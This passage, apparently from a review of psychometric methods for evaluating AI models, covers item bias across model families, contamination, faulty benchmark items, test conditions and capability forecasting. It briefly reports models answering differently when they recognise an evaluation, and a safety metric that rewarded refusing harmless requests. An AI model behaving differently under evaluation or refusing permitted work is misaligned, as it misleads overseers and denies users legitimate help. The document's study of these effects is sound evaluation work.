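Here u is an AI model's own advantage or disadvantage on one passage, and it varies around zero. When AI models are related, the analyst can keep one from each lineage or add a similar term for the lineage.

### Items that favor one family of AI models

Invariance means that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every group of test-takers. *Position* (2025), a critique of giving AI models human tests, calls it a necessary condition for comparing populations. An item violates invariance if two AI models of equal ability have different chances of success on it because they belong to different groups, which psychometricians call differential item functioning.

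Suppose an item is half a unit easier than its average difficulty for AI models in family A and half a unit harder for those in family B. If a model from each family has ability equal to that average difficulty, the model from A has a 62% chance of answering correctly and the model from B has a 38% chance. If 5% of a benchmark's items favor A in this way and none favor B, the model from A will score about 1.2 percentage points higher despite having the same ability.

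In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for such items in five benchmarks, using AI models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They first adjusted for several abilities without using the family labels, then measured how much easier or harder each item remained for each family. They kept the half of the items with the smallest family differences and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circularity, they chose the items using AI models from one set of uploaders and rescored those from another set.

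The overall rankings barely changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90 to 0.95. The table covers only pairs from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point. The last column gives the median for 1,000 random selections with the same length and mix.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed, low-difference items | Order reversed, random items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
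| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

Family differences explain only part of the effect. On the four benchmarks with extra reversals, near-tied AI models from the same family also reversed order about 10 percentage points more often than with random items. No family gained on every benchmark. Two language models labeled the items' content without being told which items were affected, and the labels showed no topic or style that distinguished the affected items.

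The shortened benchmarks may not be fairer than the originals. A model family may do better on some items because it is stronger in their subject, and Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their adjustment may have missed real differences in capability. But their result is good reason not to choose between families on a lead of less than one point unless the lead remains when the items change.

This check can't detect an advantage that applies to every item. If all the items were half a unit easier for one family, the fit would give that family half a unit more ability. The analyst therefore needs some anchor items that probably work the same way for every family. The same problem arose with translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* Checking a single item requires comparing AI models of equal ability, but the language affects their performance on the whole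 test, so the study instead compared the order of the items' properties across languages.

Once there are anchors, the analyst can give a suspect item a separate difficulty for each family and keep every other item's difficulty the same across families. If the ranking then changes, the original order depended on assuming that the suspect item had the same difficulty for each family.

### Items the AI model has seen before

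Contamination severely violates invariance because a memorized item is easy for the AI model that memorized it, however hard it is for other models of equal ability.

An AI model with an ability of 0 should score about 27% on a Rasch test where every item has a difficulty of 1. If the model has memorized 30% of the items, it will score about 49% and get an ability estimate of 0.95. Adding more items from the same benchmark would make this estimate look more precise without correcting it.

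Wrong answer keys can help detect memorization, since an AI model that works out its answers should disagree with them. Land and Bikel, whose search for mislabeled items appears earlier, used this to examine reward models, AI models trained to judge which responses people prefer. One of them, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the keys that the search had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data included 40 million comparisons from public sources, which may have overlapped with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it too closely to benchmarks of this kind. Its answers alone don't show which explanation is right, but under either one its score overstates how well it judges new responses.

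A more general check is to write new items to the same specification and compare scores on the old and new items. The new items may be slightly harder, so the evaluator should also test AI models trained before the original benchmark came out. If those models score 3 points lower on the new items and the suspect model scores 12 points lower, the other 9 points probably come from exposure to the old items. The safest remedy is to estimate ability from items that developers have never had access to, and to replace those items regularly.

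### Faulty items

Item analysis finds faulty questions from the pattern of answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the common practice of summarizing an AI model by its average score implicitly assumes the Rasch formula. Under that formula, stronger AI models have a better chance on every item, so AI models that get one item right should tend to get the others right too. An item that correlates negatively with the rest may therefore be faulty.

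For example, the answer key for an econometrics question in MMLU defines a parsimonious model as one that includes too many variables, when it is actually one that includes as few as possible. AI models that know the subject are therefore marked wrong on this question, even though they do well on others.

Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, safety, general knowledge and Thai school exams. For each one, reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious items. On the best benchmark for the method, 84% of them, or 42 items, had a clear fault. The reviewers found three main types:

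- **Wrong keys.** In a Thai question about counting nouns, scanning software had probably misread the numeral seven as a three, so the correct answer was missing from the options.
- **Ambiguous questions.** Another Thai item asks what a doctor should do if the national anthem starts during an emergency. The key prefers running back to the patient by a route where nobody can see.
- **Grading errors.** On GSM8K, the grader treated the last number in a response as the answer and rejected "15.0" when the key was "15".

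The paper also states that revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, but it gives no scores. The 2026 roadmap by Truong and colleagues gives scores for 11 AI models, and DeepSeek-R1 rises from 80.9% to 94.6% after about 8.8% of the items are removed. Removal alone can't produce that increase, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had missed every removed item, it would have scored only 88.7% on the remaining items and finished seventh. The rest of the rise must come from regrading or an error in the figures.

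Regrading is a plausible explanation for the change in ranking. The paper reports that about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions were faulty, and about 28 of those had grading problems. A grader that rejects one AI model's usual way of writing numbers could move that model far down the ranking. The case is a good reason to check the grader, but it doesn't show how much bad questions alone distort a ranking.

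The 2026 audit by Land and Bikel covered seven benchmarks and flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest AI models disagreed with the answer key, had 91.5% precision in the first 200 items, not far below the item response method's 95%. That 95% isn't comparable with the 84% in the study of nine benchmarks, because people judged the items in that study and a language model judged them in the audit.

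Many of the errors the audit found came from older benchmarks whose items had been copied into newer ones. A copied error can lower an AI model's score on several benchmarks at once, so the same error is counted several times as if it were independent evidence of weakness.

Someone should read a suspicious item before deciding whether to delete it, because valid items that measure something else can also produce negative correlations. The safety benchmarks that reward opposite behavior are an example, and deleting either kind would hide a real trade-off. The method also needs varied test-takers. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 AI models from at least ten organizations. The method can't flag an item that every AI model gets wrong, because correlations require scores that vary, so someone should read all of those items too.

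The evaluator can then correct the key or the grader where possible, drop items that remain ambiguous, rescore every AI model and refit. Cleaning a benchmark can also expose real failures. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised 15 benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found that the leading AI models of the time still failed some elementary math problems. Before the corrections, a reader could easily have blamed those failures on bad labels.

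### Test conditions

An ability estimate describes an AI model together with its prompt, tools, settings and token budget, the limit on how much text it can produce. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on theories of capability, write an item's score as

score = ability on the item + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

In human testing, analysts usually treat everything except ability as random error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. But an AI model may do consistently worse with a certain prompt format. If the evaluator uses that format for every question, adding more questions won't remove the effect.

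A token budget can lower a score in the same way. If an AI model solves 80% of the problems it finishes but runs out of tokens on 15% of all problems, it will score 68%. On Rasch items of equal difficulty, that lowers its estimated ability by 0.63 logits, although its success rate on finished problems is unchanged. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) points out that when solutions are very long, it is hard to separate failures of reasoning from failures caused by such limits. For this reason, its benchmark uses proofs of at most a few pages. Evaluators can also record how many answers the limit cut short and rerun those with a larger budget.

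Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly an AI model chooses its words, can also change the result. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between one third and 1, so its average score is 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer and scores 75%. Evaluators sometimes lower the temperature to make results less noisy, but they may then be measuring a different behavior.

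In the MMLU study by Neuhof and Benjamini, the ranking varied much less between prompt versions than between subjects. That is reassuring for rankings averaged over many prompts on a multiple-choice exam, but the study didn't vary tools or budgets. Tools and other software can have far larger effects, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

The remedy is to treat each combination of AI model and setup as a separate test-taker, or to estimate an adjustment for each setup, like the earlier bonus for developers' own tests. Anyone predicting how an AI model will perform in a product should use the estimate for the setup closest to that product.

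Some AI models also recognize when they are being tested. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites evidence that they give more socially desirable answers to personality questions when the context suggests an evaluation. Strictly speaking, then, an ability estimate describes only how a model behaves when tested.

### Ability depends on the measurement model

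Even if an estimate passes all these checks, its meaning depends on the formula the analyst chose. In the three-item example from the section on fitting, two AI models each got two items right. The Rasch formula gave them the same ability, while the 2PL, applied to the same answers, put the one that solved the hardest item well ahead.

Jo and Wilson argue that evaluators should state a theory of capability that explains what a higher score is supposed to mean and how ability produces answers. They tested seven small open-weight AI models on eight language tasks, with each question worded several ways, and analyzed the results in four ways. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly gave the same rankings.

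The skill-based analyses disagreed more. The AI models did badly at recommending movies, and the first analysis used a cognitive diagnosis model that could account for this only through low social reasoning scores. A second analysis added world knowledge as a skill. It attributed much of the failure to weak world knowledge and gave markedly higher social reasoning scores. A developer who trusted the first analysis might try to improve the wrong skill.

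The choice can also matter for picking the best AI model. When Hardy and colleagues ranked their 4,000 AI models by estimated general ability instead of the leaderboard average, the two rankings correlated at 0.86, but only one model in the top 1% stayed there. They attribute such changes to noise in the leaderboard, but some of the difference may instead arise because general ability and an average over six benchmarks are different quantities.

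To make such choices visible, Jo and Wilson propose an evaluation card that answers four questions:

1. What should a higher score mean?
2. Do the tasks share a structure, such as a common ability or a set of skills?
3. Which conditions did the evaluator vary, and which stayed fixed?
4. Do the conclusions hold under another plausible theory?

A natural reply is that evaluators can choose the measurement model that best predicts results on new tasks, without a theory of what "ability" means. In their 2026 roadmap, Truong and colleagues treat prediction as the field's main challenge, including prediction for untried items and untested AI models.

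Predicting answers to new items can often show which formula is better. Suppose the ability estimates in the three-item example were based on hundreds of such answers, and both AI models now take 20 new items like the hardest one. The Rasch formula predicts about 9 right answers for each model. The 2PL predicts about 5 for the model that missed the hardest item and 17 for the model that solved it. One of these forecasts will be clearly worse. New items could also test the two explanations of the movie results. If the AI models do well on social reasoning items that require little knowledge of the world, the second explanation is probably right.

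But someone still has to choose the new tasks. A measurement model may be best at predicting performance on exam questions and worse at predicting performance on week-long projects, and we can't calculate which matters more to a hospital or a software company. Some measurement models also make identical predictions, like the two descriptions of mathematics and law ability that differed only by a rotation, so we can't use new answers to choose between them.

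A measure can be easy to predict and still be the wrong one to use. The reversed safety average in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues was easier to estimate, but it rewarded refusing harmless requests. An evaluator who cared only about prediction might prefer it anyway, because rejecting it requires a view of what safety means.

Jo and Wilson accept that performance in actual use should be the final test, and see a stated theory as a complement to it. That seems right, provided the theory is specific enough to be proven wrong. "This score measures reasoning" rules out almost nothing. Before anyone relies on the score, an evaluator can test a more specific claim, such as "AI models with higher scores will solve more new logic problems, including ones written after their training, under any reasonable prompt."

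## Forecasting capabilities from estimated abilities

A measurement model estimates what AI models could do when evaluators tested them. To forecast, an analyst adds a second statistical model of how ability changes over time or with computing power. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Estimate the abilities of past AI models on one scale.
2. Choose what to extrapolate against, usually release date or training compute.
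3. Keep the AI models that set a record when they came out, and fit a trend to their abilities.
4. Extend the trend, allowing for errors in the abilities, errors in the trend and the scatter of AI models around it.
5. Convert the forecast ability into expected scores on named benchmarks.
6. Test the method by hiding later AI models and forecasting them from earlier ones.

Epoch AI published a forecast of this kind using index data from September 1, 2026. It fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 record-setting reasoning models (those that work through a problem at length before answering), from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year. Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the scatter of the records around each line. This gives a forecast of 170 for January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176.

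Step 5 uses the same formula as the index. WeirdML has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08, so an AI model with an ability score of 170 should get σ(0.08 × 24.6), or 88%. The interval around its ability converts to expected scores of 84% to 92%, before allowing for errors in WeirdML's difficulty and slope. On ARC-AGI, which is equally difficult but has a slope of 0.21, the expected score is 99%. ARC-AGI is no longer a useful test of the forecast, because every ability in the interval gives nearly the same score.

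The interval also assumes that the straight line continues. If the rate had doubled in June 2026, the line would reach 178 by January 1, above the top of the interval.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Ho and colleagues made a similar forecast in 2025. On their original scale, record capabilities had risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Each year's rise was about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 points on the ECI. By extending this trend, they forecast a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, equivalent to an ECI of 192.

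We can already check part of this forecast by working back from 4.4 at 0.55 units a year and converting to ECI points.

| Record-setting AI model | Release | Forecast | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 157 | 159 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 166 | 174 |

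The forecast was within about 3 points until the summer, then 8 points too low in November, an error equal to about seven months of progress at the forecast rate. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of Epoch's September interval of 164 to 174 for its release date. One such result doesn't refute the straight line, since about one new record in 20 should land above a 90% interval. Epoch also changed its method in November, and a one-point shift would move Fable 5.2 clearly inside or outside the interval.

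Forecasts do worse when developers change how they build AI models. Ho and colleagues tested something close to the worst case by repeating their forecast using only data up to the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. This forecast slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. The underestimate looks larger in Epoch's later data, where a line through the non-reasoning models gives 134 for mid-December 2024, with an upper limit of 139, but o1 scored 143.

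### Time horizons and task length

An ECI of 192 doesn't tell a reader what an AI model could do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it measures ability in hours of human work. It is a logistic measurement model in which an item's difficulty is the time a skilled person needs:

chance of success = σ(a × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human working time, h is the AI model's time horizon and a is the slope. This is the 2PL formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. When a is 1, the formula simplifies to h / (h + t). An AI model with a horizon of two hours then has a 50% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task, an 80% chance at a 30-minute task and a 20% chance at an eight-hour task.

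METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope a is 1, and a sixteenth if a is 0.5. The 80% figure is therefore the more useful one for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

Human time has an advantage over ordinary calibration because evaluators can place a task on the scale before any AI model has solved it. But it is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. Translating a long book takes a person months, mostly because there is so much text, yet it may be easier for an AI model than a one-hour puzzle. METR reduces this problem by concentrating on software tasks, so its time horizons mainly describe performance on those tasks.

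METR's horizon estimates, as collected by Epoch AI, rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 91 minutes (interval 46 to 163) for o3 in April 2025. By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, and horizons had been doubling every 129 days since 2023.

METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take 16 hours and a is 1. A model with a 32-hour horizon would be expected to complete about seven of them, and a model with a 64-hour horizon eight, so a single extra success could double the estimate. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the capabilities most relevant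 to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The scale of Ho and colleagues predicts these horizons well, with the R² of 0.85 on held-out AI models described earlier. Their formula is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The horizon must be in minutes, since GPT-5's capability of 2.65 gives 181. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months.

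Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These are probably calendar weeks of 168 hours each, not 40-hour working weeks. At a capability of 4.4, their formula gives about 1,920 hours, which is 48 working weeks or 11 calendar weeks. At 4.5, it gives 17 calendar weeks, so the difference between 11 and 17 is probably due to rounding. If so, the forecast is for tasks that would take a person a year or more of full-time work, not four months.

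Results from 2026 provide a rough check of the formula. The record ECI scores from March and late April convert to horizons of about 11 and 18.5 hours, on either side of METR's figure of 17 hours. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because the ECI now includes METR's horizons. Fable 5.2's score converts to about 124 hours, far outside the range that METR trusts.

### Extrapolating against compute

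A trend over time combines everything that developers have changed, including computing power, algorithms and data. If one of these slows down, the date alone doesn't show how much the trend should slow. Ho and colleagues therefore also fitted

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b is higher for better algorithms and data. They estimated k within three families of Llama models, because members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, or about 9 ECI points.

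They then calculated b for record-setting AI models and found that it had risen by about 0.30 units a year. Each year, developers could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the compute needed the year before. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to one-fiftieth, largely because k was 0.20 for Llama 2 but 0.12 for Llama 3.1.

This kind of formula can produce forecasts under different assumptions. If algorithms contribute 0.30 of the 0.55 units a year, the other 0.25 comes from compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth fell to twofold a year, the annual gain would fall to about 0.41 units. But slower growth would also leave researchers less compute for experiments, so algorithms might improve more slowly too, in which case the forecast would be too high.

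*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the earlier method that Kearns criticized, relates several estimated abilities to training compute. The abilities are principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmark scores that keep most of the variation between AI models. Within some model families, these components rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Because families share the components, an analyst can combine evidence from many developers without training new AI models. Kearns's objection about measurement error also applies to this method's forecasts.

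Sloth, a 2024 method from Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, builds a measurement model into the forecast by assuming that a few skills underlie all the benchmark scores. It also assumes that each family of AI models has its own starting level in each skill, but that all families gain in the same way from more parameters and training text. Cai and colleagues' *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) develops this idea by giving each family an unobserved variable for what its members have in common. This variable and an AI model's own features, such as its size, determine the model's skills.

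In practice, a small AI model's score can help forecast the score of a larger model in the same family. Suppose earlier families gained 1 unit of skill for every tenfold increase in compute, and the small member of a new family scores 30% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. Its skill is 0.85 below the benchmark's difficulty. A larger member with 100 times the compute should have a skill 1.15 above that difficulty, which gives a score of 76%. If the new family gains only 0.8 units per tenfold increase, the larger model will score 68%.

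These forecasts are most useful for a developer who plans to scale up a known recipe, because an outsider forecasting the next leading AI model usually knows neither its compute nor its recipe. The two uses also need different tests. Hiding random AI models from the fit is too easy a test, because larger members of the same family may remain in it. Hiding the largest member of each family tests scaling, while hiding every AI model released after a certain date tests whether the method works for new recipes.

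### Evidence of acceleration

A forecaster must also decide whether to extend the long-run trend or only its recent part. Epoch AI tested this with ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that met at a single date, tried 5,000 possible dates and chose the date that gave the best fit, April 8, 2024.

| | Estimate | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
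| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bent line fitted better than a single straight one, even after a penalty for its two extra parameters. It also scored better in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets under AIC, and in about 80% under the stricter BIC. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but with only 17 record-setting AI models, it is weak evidence of when. Epoch also didn't compare the bent line with a smooth curve.

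Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and an index based on the second version of WeirdML. It compared the curves mainly by how well they predicted the six months after the data used for fitting, and repeated this as the data grew.

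On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit past data on individual measures almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. These curves give very different forecasts a few years ahead.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. However, only about a year of data came from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers for reinforcement learning. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check. This difference also makes the WeirdML forecast above less reliable, because progress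 on WeirdML may not follow the index.

To estimate how soon a new acceleration could be detected, Ho and colleagues simulated AI models whose progress suddenly doubled in speed while benchmark difficulty kept rising steadily. They fitted two joined lines to the estimated capabilities and counted an acceleration if the second line was steep enough compared with the first. With moderate noise, this test detected a doubling in two to three months when every AI model sped up. With eight times as much noise, detection took about four times as long.

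But on average, the test also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. If the chance of a real doubling is 20% and the test always detects one, an alarm raises that chance to only 40%. The test is useful for deciding when to look for other evidence, as Ho and colleagues recommend. On their real data, it found a ratio of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, with a break in spring 2024. This result supports Epoch's estimate less than an independent one would, because both analyses use much of the same data.

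In September 2026, a straight line of 14 points a year still fitted Epoch's data for reasoning models. Fable 5.2 then raised the record by 11.5 points in the five months after Fable 5, a rate of about 28 points a year. Measured from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, the rate is about 21 points a year. These estimates depend too much on the starting point to establish a second acceleration yet.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

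The strongest evidence of a second acceleration comes from one developer's internal data. Anthropic gave METR access to this data, including benchmark scores for unreleased AI models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its AI models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

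The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Globaia, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. The ratio is 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Adding newer, unreleased AI models to the public ones raises the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in the rate. That reading is much harder to defend when the unreleased models are included.

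Adding other developers' AI models lowers the ratio to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, part of its apparent acceleration came from catching up, and 1.4 is a better estimate for the field. But if competitors had tuned their earlier AI models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores are too high and 1.4 is too low. METR accepts that either explanation could be right.

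METR's rough guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public slopes are reasonable evidence of faster progress at Anthropic, but they don't show what caused it.

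In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more effective labor the doubling would require. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If software and compute each contributed half of earlier progress, and compute growth hasn't changed, software progress must have tripled for the total to double. If software progress depends equally on researchers' labor and on compute for experiments, tripling it with the same compute requires nine times as much effective labor. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that the multiplier today is perhaps ten, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve.

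The calculation depends heavily on the equal shares. It also assumes that doubling the index's slope means doubling the growth of "effective compute", the combination of training compute and better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' plots against the logarithm of compute are nearly straight lines, which offers some support for this assumption, but only within families of much weaker AI models.

Forecasts depend on whether the faster rate is a one-time change. If progress continues at twice the old rate, 2027 will bring about as much as two years did before. If each gain in AI also speeds up the next, 2027 would bring four to five years' worth under the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, according to Globaia. METR's results are compatible with both scenarios.

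In either case, some earlier forecasts look too low. Three months before, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project had put the chance of progress this fast below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### When a bend depends on the scale

An ability scale has no natural unit, so any claim that progress is accelerating depends on the choice of scale. Suppose the Rasch ability of an AI developer's best model is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four successive years. An analyst could replace each ability θ with A = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with B = exp(b). The chance of success is then A / (A + B), which is the same as before for every item. The abilities become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress is steady on the original scale but accelerating on the new one. Because both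 scales predict the same test results, no test result can show which is right.

Time horizons have the same ambiguity, because they grow exponentially in hours but roughly linearly on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who reports an acceleration therefore has to say on which scale they expected linear growth.

A smooth change of scale can remove a gradual bend in a trend, but not a sudden break. If progress doubles in speed on a certain day, the change of scale stretches the slopes just before and just after that day by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2. This matters because Epoch's April comparison could not clearly distinguish a break from smooth acceleration. Reasoning models arrived at about the time of the possible break, which supports that reading, but developers changed several other things in the same months.

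If the formula fits, equal gains on the ECI multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But no single benchmark covers the whole range. The distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is estimated from easier benchmarks than the distance between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, so errors in the slopes of either group of benchmarks would stretch one part of the scale relative to the other.

Agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons doesn't fully answer the objection either. Developers train for the kinds of task in both measures, so a shift in training towards coding and mathematics could bend both curves. A forecaster can avoid much of the problem by predicting something that doesn't depend on the scale, such as when an AI model will first score 90% on a named benchmark.

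### New benchmarks and unfamiliar tasks

The index also changes. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues announced that it would include seven newly added benchmarks. If new benchmarks emphasize skills that developers have recently begun to train, recent AI models' scores rise relative to those of older models, and the trend gets steeper. Arbitrary changes can also affect the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit.

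Differences in content may explain why the two versions of the index disagree. By outside estimates, Mythos looked close to the trend on Epoch's version, but it looked well ahead of the trend on Anthropic's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. An analyst can test this by refitting the whole history with a fixed set of benchmarks, then repeating the forecast with different sets. If the acceleration appears in only one set, the forecast should cover only that kind of task.

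Projected ability is least informative about work that differs from the benchmarks. Hong tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two have nearly the same ECI. Forecasting from ECI alone would have given nearly the same result for both.

The index may still help with unfamiliar tasks if some AI models have been tested on them. Suppose AI models with ECI scores of 150, 158 and 166 succeed on 5%, 12% and 25% of a company's tasks. The log odds rise by about 0.115 for each ECI point, so an AI model at 174 should succeed on about 45%. The company should test that forecast on the next AI model before relying on it. If all three had scored zero, the results would set only a lower limit on the tasks' difficulty, and the company could not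 forecast when the first success would come.
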